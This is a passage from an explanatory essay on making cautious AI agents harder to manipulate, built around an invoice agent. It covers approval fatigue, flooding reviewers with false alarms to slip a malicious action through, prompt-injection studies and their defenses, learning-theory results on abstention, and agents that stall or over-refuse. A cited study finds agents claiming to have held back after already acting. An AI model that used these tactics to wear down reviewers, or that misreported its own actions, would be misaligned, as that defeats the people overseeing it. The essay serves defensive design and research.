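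A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents to them, but people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety. Better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

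The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code at risk, so people may be more careful in real projects. Anthropic also ran the study to support its decision to replace the prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But the gap is large, and the fall within sessions matches reports from software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), who described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure.

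In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants set their own rules in advance, but agents still carried out 148 actions that went beyond the task. Only 15 of these ran automatically. Users approved the other 133 when the agent asked.

The prompts are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, the prompt showed the user a command but not what it would do to the files. In 80, the action was approved automatically, a setting some users had turned on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

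### A clerk with time for 40 invoices

Suppose the invoice agent sends every invoice it finds suspicious to a clerk, who has time to check 40 a day. A careful check catches 90% of frauds. If more than 40 arrive, the clerk picks 40 at random and approves the rest unread. The agent's detector is perfect in one respect: it flags all four frauds that arrive each day. If F is the number of false alarms, the expected number of frauds the company pays is

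4 × [1 − 0.9 × min(1, 40/(4 + F))].

| False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are false | Share of alarms the clerk checks | Frauds paid, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 80% | 100% | 0.4 |
| 36 | 90% | 100% | 0.4 |
| 76 | 95% | 50% | 2.2 |
| 196 | 98% | 20% | 3.3 |
| 396 | 99% | 10% | 3.6 |

The first 20 extra false alarms only use up the clerk's spare time. The next 40 raise the expected losses more than fivefold, although the detector still flags every fraud.

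The clerk could instead fail closed, leaving the unread invoices unpaid. At 80 alarms a day, 40 go unread, so 200 invoices are waiting after a five-day week. A supplier who sends a flagged invoice the following Monday faces a delay of at least a week. The thief gets nothing extra, but the saboteur has delayed dozens of honest suppliers. Checking the largest payments first would be better than choosing at random, until thieves learned to ask for smaller amounts.

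Real attention probably fades gradually instead of running out at the fortieth invoice. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who is fully reliable for the first 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability per review, down to a minimum of 20%. On a set of deliberately difficult actions, the safest policy sent 64% of them to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. This result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, so it shows what fatigue would do but not how quickly people tire.

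### False alarms first, then the real attack

An attacker can use false alarms to prepare for a theft. The attacker first repeatedly makes ordinary activity look novel, until people review the alarms less carefully or loosen the rules that would have caught the fraud. The attacker then disguises the fraud as routine to get it past the weakened checks.

Turan simulated the version that exhausts a reviewer, in which the attacker hides one malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones. If the agent's guardrail sends 88% of the harmless actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions are enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time. If it sends only 26%, the attacker needs about 100 before the attack starts to work. With enough harmless actions, the malicious action gets approved about 80% of the time under either policy.

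Turan's fresh reviewer never makes a mistake, whereas Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session. Flooding would add little against people like these testers, raising the attacker's chance of success from about 83% to 95%. Flooding matters more against a reviewer who starts out attentive, as a clerk responsible for payments might. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that researchers at Google DeepMind anticipate attacks designed to cause approval fatigue or to show reviewers harmless-looking summaries.

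The false alarms can also lead a company to raise the threshold to end the needless pauses. A higher threshold lets more disguised frauds through. In the threshold model described earlier, a disguised fraud's chance of passing rose from 30.9% to 69.1%.

An attacker who can write in only one supplier's name may not need to affect the rest of the company's mailbox. If that supplier's invoices keep stalling for no good reason, the clerk may exempt the supplier from the check. The attacker can then send new bank details in the supplier's name.

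*RedHerring Attack* (2025) describes an attack with a similar aim on systems that moderate online posts. It makes an attack detector raise false alarms while the classifier the detector protects keeps labeling posts correctly. Moderators who investigate find nothing wrong, and the company may eventually stop using the detector.

People loosen checks that interrupt them, even when no attacker is involved. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules allowing some commands to run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI let every command beginning with "python" run outside the agent's restricted environment, a rule that permits almost anything. A saboteur who added to these ordinary interruptions would be encouraging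 something users already tend to do.

### Why the combination can fail

Even inattentive people catch some dangerous commands. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused only six of the 116 that the automatic check had allowed, so requiring both approvals would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Reviewers add more when they have information that the software lacks. For example, a clerk who phones the supplier about new bank details can expose a fraud even when the paperwork looks flawless.

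Supervision also takes forms that approval rates don't measure. Anthropic found that experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users did, but also interrupted the agent more often while it worked. They seem to watch the agent's overall direction instead of checking each step, which works only if they can tell when the agent has gone astray.

The attacker's other problem is that a flood of alarms is easy to see. A clerk who normally gets 20 flagged invoices a day will notice 80, especially if 60 of them have the same garbled footer. The attacker needs many false alarms but also needs the fraud to go unnoticed, and a clerk who suspects sabotage may check it more closely than on a quiet day. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested limits on repeated requests against a simulated approver. Flooding always succeeded without the limits and 45–60% of the time with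 them, for most of the designs tested.

Codex ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review* page. In interactive sessions, Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. Anthropic describes its limit as a safeguard against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want.

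A user who sees a cluster of blocks can tell that something is wrong, but not what. Anthropic's documentation attributes repeated blocks mostly to missing information about the user's systems, and suggests that an administrator add the trusted ones. This is probably the right explanation for most users, but during an attack the same advice could lead them to loosen the check. An attacker can also stay below the limits, which in Codex means causing no more than nine denials in any 50 reviews and never three in a row. A saboteur who only wants Codex to stop can cause three false denials in a row, which is enough to end its turn.

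## What theory guarantees when an agent may abstain

Learning theorists have proved that a system allowed to abstain can keep its mistakes rare even when an adversary chooses its inputs. In most of these proofs, abstaining on an adversarial input carries no penalty, so the guarantees protect the invoice agent's company from the thief but not from the saboteur. The system usually abstains when rules that fit the training data disagree, which is closer to uncertainty than to novelty. One algorithm for agents that ask for help measures novelty directly.

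### Rejecting part of a batch

In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) consider a learner that has n labeled examples and then receives n new inputs all at once. For the invoice agent, the examples would be old invoices marked genuine or fraudulent, and the inputs would be a batch of new invoices. An adversary who knows the algorithm and all the data may replace any number of the new invoices with anything. The correct labels must still follow one fixed rule from a family of rules that the learner can search.

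Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier h that labels every old invoice correctly.
2. Search the family for a rival that also labels every old invoice correctly but disagrees with h on as many of the new ones as possible.
3. If the rival disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the batch, reject every invoice on which they disagree, then search for another rival using only the invoices that remain.
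4. When no rival disagrees on more than ε of the batch, stop and let h label the rest.

Mistakes are rare because the true rule is a possible rival. If h mislabeled more than ε of the remaining invoices, the true rule would disagree with it on those, and the search would have continued. Needless rejections are rare because every rival agrees with h on the old invoices, so the algorithm would not reject any of them. Untouched new invoices come from the same source as the old ones, so it seldom rejects those either. Each round removes more than ε of the batch, so the search takes at most 1/ε rounds. This limit keeps the rejected region simple enough for the inference from old invoices to untouched new ones to hold.

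With probability at least 1 − δ, the mislabeled invoices and the untouched invoices that the agent rejects each make up at most this share of the batch:

ε = √(2d log₂(2n) / n) + log₂(1/δ) / n

Here d is the VC dimension of the family, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible combination. For d = 10 and δ = 1%, ε is about 17% with 10,000 invoices and 2% with a million. A neural network's VC dimension grows with its number of weights, so the bound is not useful for a large language model.

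The learner needs the whole batch because an adversary who finds one invoice that h gets wrong can send it thousands of times. Goldwasser and colleagues tested this attack on handwritten letters by making 3,000 nearly identical copies of each misread letter. A leading method that chose what to reject without looking at the batch failed on the copies. A simple version of the researchers' own approach kept both errors and needless rejections low.

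### Judging inputs one at a time

An agent that reads mail as it arrives can't wait for a batch. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a stream of T inputs, some from a fixed source and the rest inserted by an adversary. The learner labels each input or abstains, then sees the correct label, but is never told which inputs the adversary inserted.

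Suppose the invoice agent has to learn the amount above which a bill needs a manager's signature. So far, a bill for 4,000 didn't need one and a bill for 6,000 did. If the agent abstains on every amount in between, it never makes a mistake. An honest bill lands in the gap only if it is the largest yet that needs no signature or the smallest yet that needs one, so the nth honest bill has at most a 2/n chance of landing there. Over 1,000 honest bills, the agent therefore abstains at most about 14 times on average. Inserted bills can only narrow the gap, so they don't raise this number.

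For more complicated rules, abstaining whenever the label is uncertain would be too cautious, so the general algorithm sometimes guesses. It measures uncertainty as the chance that k random honest inputs could still be labeled in every possible way. For each possible label of the current input, it calculates how much of that uncertainty would remain. If both labels would leave at least 60%, it abstains. Otherwise, it predicts the label that would leave more, so each mistake removes at least 40% of the uncertainty, which limits the number of mistakes.

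Goel and colleagues prove that, on average, the learner makes at most d² ln T mistakes and abstains on at most 6d honest inputs, however many inputs the adversary inserts. For d = 10 and a million inputs, these limits are about 1,400 mistakes and 60 abstentions. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reduced them to about 480 mistakes and 2 abstentions.

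Both results require the learner to know the exact distribution of honest inputs, which no company knows for its mail. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, prove that this knowledge matters even when d = 1. Their adversary divides the stream into about √T blocks, each with its own source, and picks one at random to be the honest one. The learner can't tell which. Each abstention has about a 1/√T chance of falling on an honest input, and each prediction has a similar chance of being wrong. Whatever the learner does, its errors add up to roughly √T, or on the order of 1,000 in a million inputs.

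Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first guarantee that covers every family with a finite VC dimension without requiring this knowledge. Blanchard and colleagues then found the best possible trade-off, about T^a mistakes and d × T^(1−a) abstentions on honest inputs, where the designer picks a between 0 and 1. Ignoring constants, a learner with d = 1 could make 100 mistakes and 10,000 needless abstentions over a million inputs. This trade-off holds against an adversary who fixes every inserted input in advance. A saboteur who watches for a supplier's complaints and adjusts is harder to resist, and for that case Blanchard and colleagues proved similar limits only for families with more structure, such as linear classifiers.

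### Who pays for an abstention

Goel and colleagues do not penalize the learner for abstaining on inserted inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues allow the learner to reject every altered input, so if an adversary alters 300 invoices, the agent may reject all 300.

Suppose a saboteur adds a garbled footer to 50 of 1,000 genuine invoices, and three agents each handle the other 950 correctly. The last column counts each abstention as a tenth of a mistake.

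| Response to the 50 altered invoices | Bills paid | Errors if abstaining under attack is free | Errors if every abstention costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays all 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Pays 49, marks one as fraud | 49 | 1 | 1 |
| Abstains on all 50 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Under free abstention, the agent that paid none of the 50 bills gets a perfect score and beats the agent that paid 49.

In *Playing it Safe*, Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) trained an image classifier on the same principle. They added an "abstain" class, so the classifier learned which images to abstain on while it learned the labels. Training rewards only the correct label when the image is unaltered. For altered images, one version of the penalty is −ln(p_correct + p_abstain), which is small when the correct label and "abstain" together get nearly all the probability.

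On CIFAR-10, attackers could make the paper's most cautious classifier mislabel 12.1% of images, compared with 50.9% for a robustly trained classifier that never abstained. But the cautious classifier abstained on 46.5% of unaltered images and labeled only 52.8% correctly, down from 77.1%. The paper's measure of adversarial error also does not count how often an attacker could make the classifier abstain. The classifier abstained on every image of pure noise, although its training had not targeted noise, so unfamiliar input alone was enough to make it abstain.

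Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) showed in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* that when abstaining carries no penalty, an evaluation can hide how easily small changes to an input make a classifier abstain. CCAT, an earlier method, rejected only 1.82% of unaltered handwritten digits, but for 99.30% of the digits, some change of at most 0.02 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, made it reject the image.

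They propose penalizing rejections, most heavily for the smallest alterations. Suppose the attacker can move an image by up to ε, and rejecting it counts as an error if the attacker moved it by at most αε. Their theorem guarantees that a classifier with the option to reject and the best choice of safety margin can achieve an error no higher than that of an ordinary classifier facing changes of up to (1 + α)ε/2. When no rejection of an altered image counts as an error (α = 0), the option to reject halves the effective strength of the attack, much as in Tramèr's theorem. When every such rejection counts (α = 1), the guaranteed advantage disappears.

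Penalizing abstention less when the input has been altered more makes sense for images, because a heavily altered image may be impossible to classify. It makes less sense for invoices, because a garbled footer is a large alteration but leaves the bill readable, and the supplier still needs to be paid.

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, charge a fixed cost c for every abstention, measured as a fraction of a mistake. Their algorithm chooses abstentions to minimize the worst loss under any rule that fits the training data. With probability at least 1 − δ, its average loss is at most

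c × (share of inputs altered) + [2d log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ)] / n.

The second term arises because the agent learns from limited data, and it is about 3% in the earlier example with 10,000 invoices. The first term grows as the adversary alters more. If the adversary alters everything, the bound is no better than the loss of an agent that always abstains.

A better algorithm could not remove that dependence in general. In the signature example, an adversary can keep sending amounts from the middle of the gap, where either answer fits everything the agent has seen. If the right answers are as unpredictable as coin tosses, a guess is wrong half the time, while abstaining carries a penalty of c. Each such input therefore adds at least c or one half, whichever is smaller, to the agent's expected loss. A gap of 2,000, measured in whole cents, can be halved only about 17 times, but more complicated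 rules let the adversary send far more such inputs. Yu and Blanchard accordingly call free abstention "essentially necessary" when an adversary may corrupt a large share of the data.

The assumption that abstaining carries no penalty is realistic in some settings. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of a processor that guesses which branch of a program will run next and starts on it early. If it abstains, it waits for the real answer and runs the program at normal speed, so an attacker who makes it abstain only prevents a speedup. The assumption also fits junk mail that nobody needs the agent to process. It would fit the altered invoices if a clerk always had time to pay them the same day, but a saboteur can use up the clerk's time too.

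### Agents that ask for help

In some theories, instead of abstaining, the agent asks a mentor to show it what to do. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent that applies the maxmin rule to a set of world models and can hand any decision to a mentor. Under their assumptions, the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and the probability that it asks falls toward zero. Such a limit doesn't bound how many requests a saboteur could provoke.

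Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, object that such Bayesian agents need a prior that includes the true model of the world and rely on calculations that are often impractical. They propose an agent with novelty-triggered caution and support it with a proof. The agent looks up the most similar earlier case in which the mentor recommended the action it plans to take. If that case is too far from the current input, it asks the mentor for help.

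The proof depends on an assumption called local generalization. If the mentor's action is safe for one input, it must be nearly as safe for a similar input, and the added risk can grow at most in proportion to the distance between the two. Plaut and colleagues show that, even under this assumption, no agent can in general stay safe while asking the mentor few questions. An adversary can divide the possible inputs into so many independent segments that the agent never asks about most of them. The agent has to guess in those segments, and the small risks from wrong guesses accumulate until catastrophe is nearly certain, even though the mentor could have avoided it entirely.

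The agent succeeds if the mentor's policy belongs to a sufficiently simple known family. One version of this condition, finite Littlestone dimension, lets the adversary choose every input, but it excludes even the signature rule when amounts can be divided without limit. The other requires only finite VC dimension, but the adversary may then choose only a spread-out distribution of inputs, not the exact inputs. It therefore doesn't cover an adversary who writes invoices and so chooses their exact text. Plaut and colleagues left open whether finite VC dimension is enough against such an adversary.

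Under either condition, the extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor's falls to zero as T grows, and so does the share of inputs on which the agent asks. That share can fall extremely slowly. If m numbers describe each input, the bound on the share falls as T^(−1/(4m+2)), ignoring constants, logarithms and the spread of the inputs. The bound then reaches 10% after a million inputs if m is 1, but only after 10⁴² inputs if m is 10. The agent may ask less often than the bound allows, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

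For an attacker, the spread of the inputs matters most. If each input is a single number and T = 1,000, the agent asks whenever the nearest suitable case is more than 0.01 away. When all inputs lie between 0 and 1, an attacker can send about 100 that are more than 0.01 apart, and the agent will ask about each of them. When inputs can range from 0 to 10, the attacker can send about 1,000, enough to trigger a request at every step. The bound on requests grows with the distance between the most different inputs, and an attacker who can write any footer controls that distance.

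Repeating the same trick works less well for the saboteur. Once the mentor has said to pay an invoice with a certain footer, a nearly identical invoice is no longer unfamiliar, and the agent can pay it without asking. The saboteur has to keep finding new ways to make invoices unfamiliar, which is easy if a program generates the text.

The theory also assumes an unusually good mentor, who follows a fixed policy and always answers immediately. Asking takes no time and the mentor's action earns its full payoff, so the model omits the harm from a delayed payment. The theory limits the total number of requests but not their timing, so an attacker could concentrate them in the last hour before a deadline.

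*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents whose actions permanently change their situation. It proves that both the shortfall in reward compared with the mentor and the number of requests for help grow more slowly than time. This setting is closer to that of a real agent, which must also get work done and cannot start over after a mistake. The average rate of requests shrinks over time, but requests can still come in burdensome bursts.

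### Which promises survive costly pauses

The limits on mistakes still apply, because they don't depend on the penalty for pausing. If the other assumptions hold, a thief who makes frauds look routine can't get many of them past these learners.

The limits on needless pauses still hold for work the adversary hasn't touched. A few strange invoices can't make Rejectron set aside most of an otherwise normal batch. But the limit applies to the batch as a whole, not to each supplier. With a million invoices and ε = 2%, the theorem allows 20,000 needless rejections, which could include every invoice from one supplier.

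None of the theorems guarantees that the agent will finish the work under attack, but Kalai and Kanade's bound limits the resulting loss to c for each altered input. A company can reduce the total loss by making pauses less disruptive or by limiting how many inputs an outsider can alter. The guarantee of fewer requests for help holds only if something also limits how varied the attacker's inputs can be, and it protects the company's deadlines only if the mentor can keep up.

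## Designing caution that is harder to manipulate

The original invoice agent stops whenever its novelty score passes a threshold, so an attacker only has to change that score. To make this harder, the company can have the agent weigh the consequences of each step, limit how much outside text influences it, let it respond in ways short of stopping, and test it on both kinds of error. Researchers have tested parts of this design using outdated memories, missing information, false warnings and planted instructions as triggers, but none of the studies in this section tested an attack on a novelty score.

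### Weighing novelty together with consequences

How certain an agent needs to be about a fact depends on what it will do with it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, give the example of a shipping address saved sixty days ago. An agent can use it to mail routine documents but should confirm it before shipping something valuable. They prove that as the harm from a mistake grows, with everything else equal, the best choice can change from going ahead to checking first, and then to declining without checking.

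The invoice agent can use the same calculation. Let p be the probability that something is wrong with a step, L the loss the company could not recover, c the cost of a check, r the chance that the check gives the right answer, and k the cost of leaving the step undone. The expected costs are

- go ahead: pL
- check first: c + p(1 − r)L + sk
- stop: k

Here s = pr + (1 − p)(1 − r) is the chance that the check reports a problem, in which case the agent stops. The term p(1 − r)L is the loss from problems the check misses. The agent picks the cheapest option. Novelty enters through p:

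p = max[f(n), p₀]

The function f(n) estimates risk from the novelty score n. The designer sets a minimum risk, p₀, for each kind of action, for example from records of past fraud. An unfamiliar invoice can raise p, but a familiar-looking one can't lower it below p₀.

The table uses invented figures, with c = 1, r = 95% and k = 10.

| Step | p | L | Go ahead | Check first | Stop | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
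| Pay the usual bill | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 10 | Go ahead |
| Pay the same bill with a garbled footer | 5% | 1,000 | 50 | 4.5 | 10 | Check |
| File the bill with the garbled footer | 5% | 5 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 10 | Go ahead |
| Accept disguised new bank details, no minimum risk | 0.01% | 10,000 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 10 | Go ahead |
| Accept the same details, minimum risk of 1% | 1% | 10,000 | 100 | 6.6 | 10 | Check |

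The saboteur's footer now gives the company an extra check to do, with a 5% chance that the check wrongly reports a problem. The thief's email fools the agent only if there is no minimum risk. With a minimum, the agent checks every change of bank details, however routine the email looks. The drawback is that it must check every honest change too.

Spurious novelty has no effect on low-stakes steps. If L is no greater than k, going ahead always has the lowest expected loss, even when the agent is certain that something is wrong. The agent can therefore file a strange invoice or draft the payment without waiting for anyone.

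Expensive steps are still vulnerable. Suppose a more unusual footer raises p to 17% for the bill of 1,000. Checking then has an expected cost of 11.5, while stopping costs 10, so the agent stops without checking. If the check were right 99% of the time, checking would have an expected cost of only 4.5, and the agent would check. A more reliable check therefore helps against both the saboteur and the thief.

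A thief could respond by making L look small, for instance by splitting one theft into many payments. The agent should add up everything it sends to a new account and work out L from the tool it is about to use rather than from the text of the invoice. *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that the share of a task's actions that can be reversed depends on the task's tools and is known before the task begins. So an attacker who can only write an email can't change that share.

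Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, built a system that sorts tool calls into five classes by whether and how someone could undo them, and puts any call it doesn't recognize in the worst class. They applied it to 2,158 recorded runs of agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 29 runs, they could link a successful attack to a particular action, and the system would have asked for approval before all 29 actions. A simpler rule that only separates reading from writing would have asked before 18. The system would have asked before the other 11 only because it treats a visit to a web page as a possible leak.

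The classes did not reduce the number of approval requests. Over 1,209 harmless runs, the system would have made 1,904 requests, compared with 1,895 under the simpler rule. Assigning the classes also takes some judgment. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings with help from an AI model, only 75 matched the originals. Undoing an action can also cause harm. For example, restoring a saved copy of a file may erase a colleague's later work.

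Models can't be relied on to weigh consequences unprompted. In AgentAbstain, Liu and colleagues found that when models should have declined a task, they did so 58.5% of the time if the task involved changing something and 61.8% of the time if it only asked for information. Software outside the model should therefore apply the rule.

Wang and colleagues tested a more elaborate version of the calculation. When they changed only the size of the possible loss, their system checked 0% of low-loss cases, 15.8% of medium ones and 62.8% of high ones. In one simulated environment, it approved every safe action and no harmful one, and its checks cost 33.9% less than a fixed plan of checks. It did worse in a second environment, where it let a harmful action through in 7.9% of cases and approved 70.5% of safe actions. The tests used outdated or wrong memories, and no attacker adapted to the system.

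### Limiting what untrusted text can do

The invoice agent has to read text from strangers, but the company can limit how that text affects it. The company can allow the text to trigger a check against an authoritative record, such as the supplier's file in the accounting system, but not allow the text alone to cancel a check or make the agent refuse. A false compliance warning then leads to a lookup, and a note from the thief saying that someone has already verified the new account has no effect.

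The restriction has to cover data as well as commands. If the agent copies the account number from the invoice, a thief can redirect the payment without giving the agent an order. The agent should pay only to the account in the supplier's file, and should change the file only after a check. The check slows down honest changes, and relying on the file gives a thief a reason to attack it.

Some methods try to make the model itself treat outside text as data. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) compares pairs of runs that differ only in whether the model followed a planted instruction. It uses the difference between the model's internal states in these runs to find a direction associated with obeying text, then subtracts that direction wherever the model reads a tool's output. On the two models tested most thoroughly, this cut an adaptive attacker's success rate from 67% to 17.5% and from 73%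 to 18.8%. But it gave only partial protection when the attacker left a legitimate action in place and changed one of its details, as the thief does with the account number. Russinovich recommends controlling where such details come from.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defenses against an attacker who learns only how often each planted text works. Over six rounds, a language model used this feedback to improve the texts. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time against a filter called PIGuard, while the standard fixed attack never succeeded. Against another filter, DataFilter, the success rate rose from 12.6% to 33.4%.

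Defenses that restrict the agent's actions held up better. Against DRIFT, which limits the agent to a plan based on the user's request, the attack success rate rose from 2.6% to 6.4%. ROPE allows a sensitive value, such as an account number, only if it can trace the value to the user. The study broke down results by kind of task for three of these defenses, and the attack success rate was no higher than 11% for any kind.

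The protection often made the agents less useful. Without any attack, DRIFT reduced the share of tasks that Claude Haiku 4.5 completed from 70.2% to 45.6%. CaMeL, the most effective defense overall, reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. ROPE and Progent, another defense of this type, reduced it by at most seven percentage points.

Vague instructions made the attacks easier. PIGuard let through 17.3% of attacks when the user had specified the whole task, but 54.2% when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said. The company should therefore tell its agent to "pay bills that match a purchase order, to the account on file" rather than to "deal with the mail."

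Even the better results may not last. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes earlier work in which attackers who knew how a defense worked beat most of twelve published defenses over 90% of the time. It warns that researchers have mainly used fixed attacks to test newer defenses that control actions.

These studies also measure whether an attacker can make an agent do something harmful. They don't show whether the defenses keep the agent working after a false warning, which may contain no instruction. Xiao's small tests of source labels are the closest evidence on that question.

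### When a stranger's warning is true

An agent may first learn of a real danger through an untrusted channel. For example, a supplier whose systems have been hacked might write from a personal email address to warn that thieves control its bank account. If the agent ignores the message because nobody can verify the sender, the agent's company loses its payment to the thieves.

The reply is that the agent checks the message rather than ignoring it, as in Xiao's defense. Suppose one in ten such warnings is true and the bill is for 1,000. If a check that is right 95% of the time finds nothing wrong, the chance that the warning is true falls from 10% to about 0.58%. The expected loss from paying is then about 5.8, less than the 10 that stopping costs.

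This works only if the check could have revealed the danger. The supplier's file would still show the hijacked account as correct, so checking it would leave the chance of danger at 10% and the expected loss at 100. The agent needs a check that fits the warning, such as a call to the supplier's known phone number. The agent should hold the payment until someone makes that call.

An attacker can therefore still delay a large payment by inventing a danger that the records can't rule out. The restriction on untrusted text shortens the delay to the time the call takes. It doesn't help with a new supplier, because the company has no account or phone number on file for one. An employee would have to find the contact details independently, for instance in a public business register.

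### Responses short of stopping

*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes that an agent should pause only its next action, name what is missing and try to get it. The agent would ask a specific question if it lacks information, or make one limited check if it can't confirm a fact. If neither works, it would pass the task to a person with an explanation.

Researchers tested seven models under three conditions: no special instructions, a prompt telling the agent when to pause, and software that checks each action before it happens. Four of the models show the range of results.

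| Model | Hazards blocked: none, prompt, software | Safe tasks completed: none, prompt, software |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3%, 83.3%, 90.0% | 79.2%, 4.2%, 91.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7%, 75.8%, 90.0% | 29.2%, 8.3%, 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0%, 81.7%, 90.8% | 45.8%, 62.5%, 91.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8%, 63.3%, 87.5% | 91.7%, 83.3%, 75.0% |

The prompt made GPT-4o almost useless on safe tasks, much as a cautious prompt made agents easier to stop in Xiao's experiment. The test of the prompt had no attacker and only 24 safe tasks, each worth 4.2 percentage points. But for GPT-4o and Claude, the gap between the prompt and the software is too large to be due to chance results on a few tasks.

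When the invoice agent receives a strange invoice, it should first gather information. It can check the account, amount and order number against the company's records in seconds, which is usually enough to defeat the saboteur's footer. An attacker could respond by sending many strange invoices, but automatic lookups use few resources.

The agent can then do a trial run, preparing the payment without releasing it. A small test payment would prove little, because it would go through whether the account belonged to the supplier or a thief. The trial has to produce information that could expose a fraud, such as whether the name on the account matches the supplier's, although a determined thief might open an account under a similar name.

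Next, the agent should finish whatever the problem doesn't affect, including the other invoices in the batch, so that a saboteur delays one bill instead of fifty. But a half-finished task can be worse than an untouched one. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, seven models canceled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it were contradictory. The agent should therefore complete its checks before taking the first step it can't undo.

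Finally, the agent can ask someone, but the answer may carry an attack. *ASPI* (Sehwag, Shan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that had complete instructions with agents that first had to ask for a missing detail, where the planted instruction could arrive with the answer. Attacks on OpenAI's o3 succeeded 1.8% of the time when it had complete instructions and 34.0% when it had to ask. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rates were 2.2% and 35.7%, and a filter adapted to these attacks only reduced the second rate to 27.0%.

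The attack works only if someone can add text to the answer. That is unlikely when a clerk replies inside the company's own software, but easy when the agent emails a supplier whose mailbox the thief controls. The agent should therefore ask the clerk, who can phone the supplier. The software should accept only a yes, a no or a missing value as a reply, which makes the exchange less flexible but leaves little room for instructions.

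### Limits, second signals and spot checks

An agent that can keep checking or asking forever is easy to stall. *VReAct* (2026) limits how many times each stage of checking can reject the agent's work. Once the agent reaches the limit, it abstains and names the stage that failed. A saboteur could use up these attempts to force an abstention. If the agent went ahead at the limit instead, a thief would use them up to get an action past the checks.

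A separate review limit for each supplier reduces the damage an attacker can do. If each supplier can use at most two of the clerk's 40 daily reviews, an attacker who controls one supplier's mailbox can use only 5% of them, and would need 20 suppliers' mailboxes to use them all. Further suspicious invoices from that supplier stay unpaid in their own queue, and the agent reports the pattern to a manager. The attacker can still delay that supplier's payments. Messages from unknown senders should share a single limit, because anyone can create new addresses.

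A second signal helps only if the attacker can't control both. If the clerk calls a phone number printed on the invoice, the thief may answer. A second signal can also give the saboteur another target. If either signal can stop a payment and each wrongly flags 5% of honest invoices, together they stop nearly 10%. Signals based on an invoice's text should therefore only trigger checks, while a mismatch with the records can stop the payment.

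Random spot checks catch some frauds that look routine. If a clerk checks 5% of payments at random and notices 90% of the frauds among them, each fraud has a 4.5% chance of being caught. The chance of catching at least one is 37% over ten frauds and 60% for a supplier who slowly inflates 20 bills. A thief who needs only one large payment faces just the 4.5% chance, so large payments need a separate check.

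An attacker can also undermine the spot checks by sending junk invoices. If the clerk checks a fixed number of invoices, the junk lowers the chance of picking the fraudulent one. If the clerk checks a fixed share, the junk creates more work. Sampling only from payments that are ready to go out avoids both problems, because junk never reaches that stage.

### Refusals are unfinished checks

If the agent uses a language model to check invoices, software has to treat a refusal from that model as no answer. This is easy to get wrong because, as Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains, when safety classifiers stop a response, the refusal reaches the developer's software as a successful reply. In a batch of requests, the refused one is labeled "succeeded". To detect a refusal, the software has to read a separate field that gives the reason the response ended. A company that monitors only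 errors won't notice the refusals.

Anthropic recommends retrying on another model, because the same model will usually refuse again. If the second model also refuses, the invoice should go to the clerk. An attacker could write text that both models refuse, but this would only delay the invoice. Giving each invoice its own conversation requires some repeated processing, but it keeps a refused passage from blocking work on the other invoices.

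The opposite mistake is to trust an agent when it says it has refused. Liu and colleagues found 115 runs, or 2.6% of those that called for abstention, in which the agent claimed to have held back but had already taken the action or given the answer. The company's software should check in the bank's records whether a payment went out.

### Testing and training on both errors

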